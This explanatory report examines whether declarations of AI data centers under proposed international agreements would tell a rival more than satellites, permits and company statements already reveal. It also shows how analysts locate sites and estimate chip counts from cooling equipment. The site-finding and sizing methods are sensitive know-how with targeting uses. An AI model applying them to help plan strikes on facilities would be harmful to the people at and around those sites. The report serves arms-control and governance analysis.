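# How much AI compute declarations would add to what a rival can already see of data centers

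## What is an AI compute declaration, and what does an attacker need to know?

An AI compute declaration is a formal statement in which a state or company, under an agreement or a law, lists its AI data centers, chips or computing capacity. Researchers who design agreements to limit or monitor AI usually start from such declarations, because a government that holds back its own AI industry will want to know that its rivals are doing the same. But a list good enough for checking compliance is also a list of targets. How much it would help an attacker depends on what a rival could already learn from satellites, permits, company statements and spies.

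An AI data center is one or more nearby buildings that house chips specialized for AI. A large site with many buildings is called a campus. To compare sites with different chips, analysts usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

Training a leading model takes so many arithmetic operations that developers can finish in months only by spreading them over very many chips. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have taken sixteen H100 chips about six years, by the arithmetic in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) put frontier development near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips as of early 2025.

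One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 300,000 of them draw about 210 megawatts. The processors and network switches around the chips add to the site's IT power (the power that its computing equipment draws), and cooling adds to the site's total. Sites with frontier hardware, meaning the newest AI chips in clusters large enough to train or run the most capable models, therefore need hundreds of megawatts, which requires substations and transmission lines that are hard to hide.

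Chips are also the input to AI that governments can most easily count. Data and algorithms take up little space, and it is hard to prove that no copy exists. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a state can readily show that a facility exists but can hardly prove that it has no hidden ones. Inspectors therefore start from a list of declared sites, which are limited in number, and search separately for omissions. Because the stock of chips is finite, each chip they account for at a declared site is one fewer that could be in a secret project. Arms control has long relied on such lists. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, gave one another inventories of their capital ships.

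### What the proposals would have states declare

Four publications give a fair idea of what a declaration might contain. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, wrote a full draft treaty. An earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), surveys ways to check compliance. Baker and colleagues, several of them at the think tank RAND, describe six largely independent layers of verification that all serve to check declarations: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Harack and colleagues compare several kinds of agreement and ask which ones states could verify.

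| Proposal | Smallest cluster in scope | Contents | Updates | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Location; type, quantity and serial numbers of chips; the links between them | At least every 90 days, plus 14 days' notice of chip transfers | A joint technical body, which passes everything to the United States and China |
| Scher and Thiergart | No fixed figure | Data center locations; identity, number and owners of the chips | A running registry | A central regulator, with international inspectors on site |
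| Baker and colleagues | Thousands of high-end chips | Who owns large clusters and, separately, what the clusters do | At intervals that the parties choose | A government body or a third party |
| Harack and colleagues | No fixed figure; small data centers matter too | Locations of some or all data centers; for on-site checks, the equipment and its arrangement | New inspections when hardware changes | Other states, directly or through an institution |

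The MIRI threshold of sixteen H100s is very low. Those chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly a twenty-thousandth of the 210 megawatts worked out above. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose the number as a compromise, and they concede that clusters this small will be hard to find. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own that many, and reaching the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations on them would take two years.

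The register would list consolidated facilities rather than every server closet. The draft gives states 120 days to bring all clusters above the threshold into monitored facilities, and clusters of under 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to merge into a manageable number of sites. The first register is due on the day of that deadline. The agreement would therefore change the targets as well as what a rival knows about them, because it would gather scattered chips into fewer, larger sites.

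The MIRI register has no field for building plans. The draft leaves much technical detail to later annexes, so it does not settle whether "location" means a campus, a building or a hall. It defines a cluster as chips that stand together or share fast links, which suggests something close to a chip count for each building. The START I nuclear treaty of 1991 went further, because under it the United States and the Soviet Union concluded a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams.

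For AI, inspections would be more likely than declarations to reveal the layout. Harack and colleagues describe how a state could prove that a data center holds certain hardware and no other. It would show inspectors that the buildings match their design specifications and that the equipment's identity, configuration and connections match expectations. Inspectors who confirmed this would learn the floor plan even if the declaration omitted it.

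The last column of the table may matter most for the risk of attack. The MIRI draft bars its technical body from filtering or withholding anything from the United States or China, including inspection results and monitoring data as well as registers, so each country would hold the other's complete file. Baker and colleagues want declarations to stay confidential, and they consider special hardware that would run an agreed test on protected data and release little beyond the result. They treat this protection as optional for lists of who owns which cluster because they regard those lists as less sensitive than records of use, which would include the models themselves.

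They acknowledge in a footnote that an adversary could abuse ownership declarations to choose military targets, but answer that a similar risk did not stop Washington and Moscow from telling each other where their nuclear bases were. They add that deterrence and shielding could lower the risk. The precedent is good evidence that rivals will sometimes accept the exposure, but it doesn't show how much either side learned beyond what its own satellites had already found.

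Not every scheme requires a state to disclose exact locations. Scher and Thiergart discuss chips that would report their position by timing signals to a network of servers. This could reveal only the general area, though they expected secure versions to take at least two years. Harack and colleagues suggest that inspectors could verify a data center built into containers before its owner moves it to an undisclosed place. They propose this for militaries and think commercial operators may care much less about keeping locations secret.

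Scher and colleagues, by contrast, count some of the exposure as a benefit. They write that consolidated chips are easier to watch and disable, and that a credible threat to disable them should deter a state from breaking the agreement. Their draft has an article on "protective actions" against violators. A register built on this design would be partly intended as a target list, at least against a state that cheats. The remaining worry is that a rival could use it against a state that complies.

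### Two domestic precedents

The US government has already asked companies for some of this information. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement applied to machines in a single data center with fast network links and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At the 16-bit speed that Scher and colleagues use to define an H100-equivalent, that is about 101,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times their threshold. In September 2024 the department proposed quarterly reporting, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

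The European Union's reporting rules for data centers are part of its energy policy. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a supplementary regulation of 2024 require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power (enough to run at most about 700 H100s) to report every year to a European database. Operators report each site's location, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use, but not its number of AI chips. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The European Commission publishes totals by country and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

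Neither scheme was meant to inform a rival. An American company would have reported to its own government, and a European operator reports to national authorities and the Commission, so a foreign attacker would have to steal the files or wait for a leak. The two precedents show that officials can define a threshold and collect the data, but they show little about what happens when the recipient is an adversary.

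### The items of a target picture

A target picture is everything an attacker knows about a set of possible targets: where they are, what they do, how much they matter and what state they are in. A declaration could fill in one part of this picture without changing the rest, so each part needs to be considered separately.

An attacker first needs to know that a site exists. A declaration reveals nothing new about this if the owner has already announced the site in a press release, or if the owner is hiding the site and doesn't declare it. It can, however, reveal sites that nobody hid but nobody outside had noticed. The attacker also needs to know where the site is. For a large building, this usually comes with knowing that it exists, since anyone who spots the site on an image also sees its location. But an attacker might know from sales records that a company bought 20,000 chips without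 knowing where the company installed them.

Function means whether a building does AI work, and of what kind. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can separate AI data centers from others, and note that data centers may even resemble other industrial buildings. A register that covers only AI facilities would identify every building it lists as one. It would not show whether the chips are used to train new models, answer customers' questions or do military work. That information belongs in the declarations of use, which Baker and colleagues would protect much more heavily.

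A site's importance is how much its owner would lose if the site were lost. Chip types and quantities convert directly into H100-equivalents, but an attacker also needs the national total. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is half of a national stock of 200,000 but a tenth of a stock of a million. An attacker could get the site's figure from a single entry in a register but would need the whole register to get the national total.

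The internal arrangement of a campus covers which buildings hold frontier hardware, which hold older machines or offices, and how the buildings depend on one another. The declared links between chips show part of this, namely which groups of chips work together as one cluster. Information about current status goes out of date faster, because buildings go up, stand empty until they have power, fill with chips and later receive newer ones. A register that states renew every 90 days can be three months out of date, but under the MIRI draft's notice of transfers, the other side would learn of a move of chips two weeks before it happened.

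Unlike the other items, completeness is a property of the whole list rather than of any single site. An attacker who wants to punish or coerce a rival needs to know of only one valuable target. For a disarming strike, which is meant to destroy most of a rival's capacity at once, the attacker needs to know that nothing large is missing from the list, and no number of separate sightings can prove that.

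### Added information and three baselines

The argument about declarations depends on how much a declaration would add to what a given rival would know without it. Harack and colleagues describe the case where it would add nothing when they discuss the trade-off between transparency and security. If a rival's own monitoring has already uncovered everything that a verification measure might accidentally give away, the measure does not reduce security, because "there is nothing more to reveal."

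Most real cases will fall short of that limit, by different amounts for different items. Suppose a rival knows exactly where a campus is and estimates that it holds between 80,000 and 120,000 H100-equivalents. A declared figure of 100,000 would add nothing about the campus's location but would narrow the estimate of its importance. It might also make the rival more confident without changing the estimate, which could matter to a cautious military planner. This assumes that the rival believes the figure. A false or partial declaration that nobody checks may add very little or may mislead, so the inspections that make a declaration useful for arms control also make it useful for targeting.

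The comparison has to count only what declarations themselves add. The MIRI draft would forbid states from interfering with one another's satellites and other monitoring, or hiding things from that monitoring. A rival would therefore see more under such an agreement even if no state filed a declaration.

What a rival knows without the declaration depends on who the rival is, and three baselines cover most of the range. The lowest is a public analyst who works from open sources such as commercial satellite images, permits, company statements and press reports. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of large AI data centers, works at this level. The middle baseline is a state with modest intelligence services. It has the same open sources, can pay for more images, and may have an informant in a construction firm or access to some intercepted messages, but it has few or no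 spy satellites and cannot look everywhere. The highest is a major power such as the United States or China, with its own satellites, large-scale interception of communications, human sources and hackers.

Very little about that third baseline is public. Scher and colleagues judge that intelligence agencies probably know where the large AI data centers are and could probably track down sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They think it is unclear whether agencies could find sites with 1,000 chips, and they expect finding sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful. They thought that a state could too easily hide AI chips among other computers or build a secret data center, and that searching for buildings might be effective only for sites above about 50,000 chips. The estimates differ partly because they address different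 questions, since a site that a company runs openly is easier to find than one that a government is trying to conceal. Both are informed guesses by outsiders, and no agency has published a figure to test them against.

Open sources therefore show only the minimum a major power knows. It can establish anything a public analyst can, and it surely knows more, by an unknown margin. Comparing a declaration with the open record thus gives an upper limit on what a major power could learn from the declaration. It would actually learn less, perhaps much less. For a state with modest intelligence capabilities, the comparison gives a closer estimate.

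## Which AI data centers can a rival already find?

Public searches for AI data centers usually start with written sources. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, commercial databases and its own older list of chip clusters. It then uses satellite images to find a site's exact location and follow its construction.

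### From a county to a building

For example, the researchers found an Amazon site in Madison County, Mississippi. They learned of Amazon data centers in the state from the *New York Times*, then read that some were in this county. That left roughly 1,900 square kilometers to search. For such searches they use Google Earth and free pictures from Sentinel-2, a satellite mission of the European Union's Copernicus program. They saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and closer views showed buildings that could be data centers. In a sharper picture, the site matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

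The last step works because companies reuse their designs. Once an analyst knows what one Amazon building looks like from above, the next one is much easier to recognize.

When images are inconclusive, the researchers go back to documents. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their backup diesel generators pollute the air, and local governments typically post many of their permits online. The applications often include the address, the owner, the planned number of buildings and blueprints. The researchers also find some sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta campus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

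### What an AI data center looks like from above

Data halls and warehouses are both large, flat-roofed buildings, so Epoch AI identifies a modern AI data center by the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation outside the building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how sharp an image must be to show these features. Resolution here means the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image.

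| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, large new buildings | Bare ground, later a big pale rectangle | 10 meters (free images) | Warehouses and factories start the same way |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 centimeters | Some designs have no clear cooling equipment outside |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | 50 centimeters for the boxes, under 30 for the fans | Shapes differ between companies and countries |
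| Backup generators | Plain, narrow boxes in rows beside the hall | 50 centimeters | They have few distinctive marks of their own |
| Substation | Gray lot with transformers and steel frames | 50 centimeters | It may be indoors, or may serve a neighbor |

Free satellite images show much less detail than paid ones. A generator the size of a shipping container covers about 30 square meters, less than a third of a pixel in the free Sentinel-2 images. Free images can therefore show that someone is building something large, but an analyst needs paid images, or whatever Google Earth has of the site, to see that it is a data center.

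These signs aren't foolproof. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as newer chips produce more heat in the same space. Ordinary cloud data centers also have generators, chillers and substations, so these three features are better for telling data centers from warehouses than for telling AI data centers from other kinds. Scher and Thiergart's doubt on that point is still partly justified. A rival can usually identify an AI site by its large amount of cooling, together with whatever the owner has said about it.

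### How much of the world's AI capacity is on the public map

Epoch AI's map of AI data centers has grown quickly. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) introduced the map in November of that year with 13 large American sites. They held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered to customers worldwide, a share Epoch AI rounded to 15%. By mid-September 2026, the map had 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3, 2026 was 46%, and Epoch AI now lists 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts.

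The mapped sites' estimated 46% share of the world's AI computing capacity has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, because it is a ratio of two estimates. The numerator is the capacity that the researchers attribute to the sites they have mapped, most of it inferred from cooling equipment and likely chip types. The denominator, which represents all the AI chips in the world, comes from a separate database of chip sales.

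The 46% figure probably understates what a rival could find. Most of the increase since 2025 came from more work by the researchers, who had begun with only the largest American sites, so the sites they added later were not necessarily hidden before. Epoch AI also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024 and gives priority to the largest ones. The first 13 sites covered about 15% of world capacity. A net 13 more, added between mid-September and early December, raised the figure by only two points, although the world total was also growing. One would expect this pattern if most of the big sites were already in the database and the remaining capacity were in smaller or older ones, but it doesn't prove that. The database includes only sites that somebody found, so it can't show how often a search fails.

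The 46% figure is even less useful for judging how exposed any one country's data centers are, such as China's or the United Arab Emirates'. Most of the mapped sites are in the United States, while the total from chip sales covers the whole world. As a hypothetical example, if the United States had three quarters of all AI chips and Epoch AI had mapped 60% of those, global coverage would be 45% even with no sites mapped elsewhere. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the map more balanced, but this mostly adds sites rather than capacity.

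### The United States, China and the Gulf

Data centers in the United States are unusually easy to study because local governments publish so much about them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the entry for a large site in Nebraska, lists regulatory filings among the sources for its timeline. Permits describe planned buildings, so an analyst can learn about one before anyone clears the ground. However, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* points out that state and local laws differ and that not all construction information is public.

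China publishes less, but large Chinese sites can also be found through public sources. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a campus near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. A ceremony marked the start of work in October 2023, and Epoch AI has since collected seven high-resolution images. It also used Huawei's disclosures and a September 2026 local government announcement that one building had passed a step in its completion paperwork. These sources provide less information than an American permit file would, but enough to follow the campus building by building.

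The second example is a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts its capacity at 123,000 H100-equivalents. The campus's operator, the Chinese data center company VNET, announced a signing ceremony with the city government in March 2024, and images show land being cleared that month. The timeline after that comes almost entirely from images. The campus's location is public, but the researchers can only guess that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, owns and uses the chips.

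The press can also report on Chinese projects well before they operate. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites Bloomberg reports that DeepSeek plans a roughly one-gigawatt site in Ulanqab, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The reports rely on people familiar with the project, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan. If the reports are right, anyone looking for the site has the same kind of clue that led to the buildings in Mississippi, although Ulanqab is almost thirty times the size of Madison County.

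The Horinger and VNET campuses together hold about 204,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total supply at 2.8 million, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The two campuses would be about 7% of the central estimate, or between 4% and 11% across the range. This is only a rough comparison, because ChinaTalk's total includes computing that Chinese firms rent abroad through the cloud, and these are only two sites. Even if a rival can see a country's biggest campuses, most of that country's chips may be elsewhere.

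Owners in the Gulf often provide the first clue to a large AI data center by announcing it, because they want customers and investors to hear about it. The Federation of American Scientists study describes one such project, a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, but no official announcement had yet confirmed a data center there. The developer, Khazna, announced the project on October 15, 2024, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground. An analyst could have seen the yards months before the announcement but would have had little reason to connect them with AI chips.

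Khazna's later statements were less reliable. In April 2025 it reported that the steel structures were complete. Images show unfinished foundations earlier that month and steel only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "complete." The company's announcements were therefore good evidence of the site's location but not of its condition.

Gulf and Chinese sites also look different. Substations in the Emirates may be indoors because of the heat, and Epoch AI notes that Chinese ones are often inside a plain rectangular building, though cables still come out of it. This makes one of the three features harder to spot, which would matter to someone scanning unfamiliar ground but much less to someone who already knows the town and the developer.

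### Searching without a clue

Satellite images are much less useful when a rival doesn't already know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that they are far better for tracking construction than for finding data centers from scratch. Construction changes a large area over many months, so it stands out in a series of images, while a finished data center hardly changes apart from the cars in the parking lot. Its buildings may also be too generic to recognize without a hint, and clouds can block the view for long periods in rainy regions.

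Paid images are also expensive, at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer according to the study. At the lowest price, one pass over Madison County would cost about $29,000, and one pass over all of China (about 9.6 million square kilometers) would cost around $144 million. Someone would then have to examine the images. The study describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual, partly because data centers look so much like other industrial buildings.

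These limits affect the three baselines differently. A research group can't search a continent, so it depends on clues. A state with modest intelligence services could search a few provinces, especially if its informants or the press narrowed down which ones. A major power can use chip shipments or intercepted messages to decide where to point its own satellites, so the study's conclusion about public imagery is weak evidence of what a major power can find.

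New sensors may make blind searches easier. The study mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that records heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. A data center gives off nearly all the electricity it uses as heat, so a thermal image might show that a building is operating even when its chillers are hidden. The study leaves this possibility to future research.

### What happened to commercial images during the 2026 war

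Open sources are a useful baseline only if they stay open, and some of them closed in 2026. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began a war on February 28, the two largest American satellite image companies limited the images they sold of the region. One of them, Planet Labs, which photographs most of the world's land once a day, announced on March 6 that it would hold new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby areas for four days. Such pictures usually reach customers within a few hours, according to Al-Monitor's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026).

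The Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on March 11 Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran. On April 4 Planet stopped general releases for the region indefinitely, after the US government asked all image providers to withhold pictures voluntarily. Vantor, the other large American company, also restricted access but said it was following its own policy. The government can legally order such limits through the licenses it issues to American satellite operators, but it has never formally done so.

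The limits spread beyond American companies and, to some extent, beyond the Middle East. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* reports that in July the European Union, at Washington's request, began delaying Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 data for part of the Sea of Oman by 24 hours. In October the American reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that it had been unable to deliver sharp images of much of the Middle East and of some places in Europe and North America. By then the closed zones had shrunk considerably.

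Planet began to restore access in early July. It reopened about 250,000 images taken since March 9, according to Kener's *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (2026, in Russian). In late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* opinion piece, still called the restoration partial.

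Iran seems to have lost little when American companies withheld satellite images. It has its own sources, including a satellite that a Chinese company built and launched, and in May the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying it with images. Iranian state-affiliated media published pictures of damaged American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) recounts that the *Washington Post* located 128 of these pictures and checked 109 against free Sentinel-2 images. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that foreign sellers, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the places that American companies had stopped showing. Those who lost access were mostly journalists, aid groups and researchers.

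The restrictions matter even less for the location of a data center. Planet said it wanted to keep its pictures from helping adversaries target allied personnel and civilians. A delay protects things that move, such as troops and aircraft, but a picture from the previous year still shows where a data center is. The restrictions could hide only recent changes, such as a building that went up in the Gulf between March and July.

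Some states are more exposed than Iran was. In 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to unclassified satellite images that the US government buys from American companies. A state that depends on one foreign supplier for images can lose access to them at short notice, and a compute declaration would then be more useful to it. Even then, the added information would be about new construction, because the state would still have its old images of existing sites.

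### What a declaration adds about the location of a gigawatt campus

A declaration would add almost nothing about the location of a campus of around a gigawatt. Among the sites that Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from one year to 3.6 years. Sentinel-2 passes over most land about every five days, so even the fastest of these projects would appear in around 70 sets of free images, though clouds would spoil some of them. Owners also tend to announce projects of this size, and they have to deal with power companies, local officials and thousands of workers.

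A rival that was watching the area at all would also know of a site well before the first declaration that included it. A chip register like the one that Scher and colleagues propose would list a campus only once it had chips in it. By then the land would have been cleared months earlier and the halls would be standing. Epoch AI's timelines for the VNET campus allow about three months between when a building's structure is complete and when it starts operating.

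Declaring the address of an American campus would tell a rival nothing new, since even a public analyst would already have it. For a Chinese or Gulf campus, a major power would almost certainly have the location already. A declaration might save a state with modest intelligence services some searching, for instance if press reports had named only a city as large as Ulanqab and several industrial projects were under way there. Without the declaration, that state could probably still find the campus by buying some images and having an analyst study them for a few weeks.

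An honest declaration is more likely to show a rival an unknown data center below about 100 megawatts than an unknown gigawatt campus. Many of the smaller data centers are in ordinary buildings that nobody has tried to hide. Public maps can't rule out an undetected gigawatt campus, but it would have to avoid detection by every major power's satellites during at least a year of construction and for as long as it ran. An owner who went to that trouble would probably not declare it.

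## How closely can chip counts be estimated from outside?

Satellites can't see the chips inside a building, so an outsider has to estimate their number from outdoor equipment, mainly the cooling units. An honest declaration would replace that estimate with the owner's count, so how much it adds depends on how far off the estimate is likely to be.

### From cooling fans to chips

Since nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, Epoch AI counts the cooling units in a sharp satellite image and estimates the capacity of each one from its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers derived these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They then calculate IT power:

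IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is a number somewhat above one. It allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system removes along with the heat from the computers. The whole facility, including the cooling system itself, draws more power again:

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a facility's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence about a site.

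The next formula goes from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and network parts that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 B200 chips, the two overheads multiply to about 1.74.

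The last formula makes different chips comparable:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the theoretical peak speed of one H100 when it works with 8-bit numbers.

Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, is one example. Epoch AI's preferred estimate of total power for one of its eight buildings is 147 megawatts. Dividing by 1.4 gives 105 megawatts of IT power. A B200 in this kind of server draws about 1.2 kilowatts, or 2.09 kilowatts including overheads, so the building could hold roughly 50,000 of them. Each B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, which gives a total of about 126,000 H100-equivalents.

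Epoch AI's database entry *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 megawatts of IT power and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents for the whole campus. An eighth of each figure is 103 megawatts and 127,000 H100-equivalents, very close to the worked example. The match confirms the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence that the inputs are right because the entry relies on much the same model.

The estimate depends on its inputs. With a PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4, the same building would have about 122 megawatts of IT power and room for 59,000 chips. The entry also lists Nvidia's newer B300 among the chips on the campus. A B300 draws around 1.4 kilowatts in the equivalent rack, and a building full of them would hold only about 43,000. Both assumptions are reasonable, and the building would look the same from above under either one.

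Company statements can settle such questions, but their units are often ambiguous. A GB200 is a package that contains two B200 chips, and an NVL72 server contains 36 of these packages. According to Epoch AI, "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 B200s. A reader who took the number to mean packages would count 100,000 chips, and one who took it to mean servers would count 3.6 million. A declaration with an agreed definition of a chip would prevent this error, even if the company had already published the number.

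### How accurate are the power estimates?

Google's site in Omaha is the cleanest test of the first step. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and Epoch AI estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts using its model. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 211.7 megawatts by the industry's usual rule. The two figures differ by less than 1%.

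However, 210.5 megawatts is the heat that the towers could remove, not the power of the computers. Epoch AI's entry for the site gives each Omaha building only 79 megawatts of IT power, a little over a third as much, possibly because Google installed spare cooling. An analyst who measured the towers perfectly and applied an ordinary cooling overhead would have estimated the building's power at about twice Epoch AI's figure.

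Omaha is one of two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, and the model's estimates were nearly perfect in both. For other cases, the researchers used a different reference, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and the model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The errors were larger at first, and the researchers then tuned the model partly on these same reference data. The range therefore describes how well the model fits sites the researchers already knew about, and its estimates might be less accurate for an unfamiliar site.

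A further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, the true figure would be between about 71 and 140 megawatts four times out of five. Based on product specifications, the estimates could be off by up to a factor of two either way, because the same cooling unit can run at different settings, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

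Outside analysts do better when they can combine several kinds of evidence. For Abilene, they had six estimates of total power, including some from direct reports and some from their own cooling and chip models. These ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, which corresponds to 48,000 to 65,000 B200s with the overheads from the worked example. An air quality permit can provide another estimate of power, since it lists the number and size of the backup generators, and operators often install enough of them to carry the full load. But some install much less, and this is increasingly common at the largest AI sites.

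The range is wider for Colossus, the data center that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300. As the Federation says, these are consistent, but many other figures would also fit so wide a range. Comparing substations gave a more precise estimate. The local utility had published the planned capacity of one substation, 150 megawatts. Another on the same site looked about the same size, which suggested a further 150 megawatts, and this matched an expansion the utility had announced.

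The company was the best source for the number of chips at Colossus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records 150,000 H100s and 50,000 slightly newer H200s in February 2025, around the time that Musk gave those figures. A rival could have read them online without counting cooling fans.

Owners can also exaggerate. Musk claimed that a second Memphis site, Colossus 2, had a capacity of one gigawatt. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put its cooling at only 350 megawatts, based on satellite images. An estimate that is off by 40% can still expose an exaggeration of that size.

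Competent analysts can also draw somewhat different conclusions from the same equipment. *xAI's Colossus 2*, a report by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, counted 119 air-cooled chillers on the site in August 2025. It estimated that they provided about 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for roughly 110,000 chips in GB200 NVL72 servers. Using Epoch AI's figures for overhead, the same 200 megawatts would be enough for at most 96,000 chips, and fewer after subtracting heat that doesn't come from computers.

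### Where the method fails

The worst published mistake concerns Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin. Epoch AI mistook its air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, which remove much more heat for a fan of a given size, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of its size, and they later learned what the equipment was. An estimate that was 60% too high would have been harder to catch, particularly in a country with no permit to compare it with.

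Some buildings have few or no visible features that the model can use. It does not currently cover Amazon's standard design, for example, which has no obvious fans outside. New designs in China may cause similar problems. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a campus in Ulanqab that the SemiAnalysis team toured in September. The campus will have up to 800 megawatts of IT power and a cooling system without central chillers. An analyst who had only pictures and assumed the usual cooling equipment could easily misjudge its capacity.

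These failures partly support the argument Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the supply of computing power for AI, made in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking it. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, they held that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from images. The cooling model that Epoch AI published in 2025 largely resolved their objection about power capacity, at least for large sites with visible equipment.

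Cooling units indicate how much power a building could use, but they reveal less about how much it actually uses. The Federation points out that analysts can count the cooling towers but can't determine how fast the fans turn. The units also don't show whether a finished building has its servers yet.

This can matter more than any error in the model. Two versions of Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, a survey of the project's American sites, both estimate that four of Abilene's eight buildings are operating. One gives a current capacity of 0.6 gigawatts and 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the version in Epoch AI's newsletter gives 0.3 gigawatts and 250,000. One is presumably a correction of the other, but they differ by a factor of two even though Abilene is among the best documented AI campuses in the world.

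### The type of chip

Heim and Pilz's doubt about chip types still applies, because nothing outside a building shows which model of chip is inside. When the owner hasn't disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the company was buying, and assumes that they go into service about three months after the sale. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 contains B200s.

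Epoch AI's estimates for Omaha differ tenfold between buildings with the same power, entirely because of the generation of Google's own AI chips it assumes for each. The site has three operating buildings, each with 79 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the first, which opened in April 2024, has the computing power of about 40,000 H100s. Its estimates are 48,000 for the second and 111,000 for the third, which it thinks opened in June 2026. It expects two more buildings of the same power in 2028, with the equivalent of about 304,000 and 401,000 H100s.

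The same is true between countries. Epoch AI's estimate for Abilene works out to about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. For the VNET campus in Ulanqab, where it assumes Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, the figure is about 560. Anyone who guessed wrong about whose chips were in a Chinese building would misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of more than two, even with a perfect measurement of its power.

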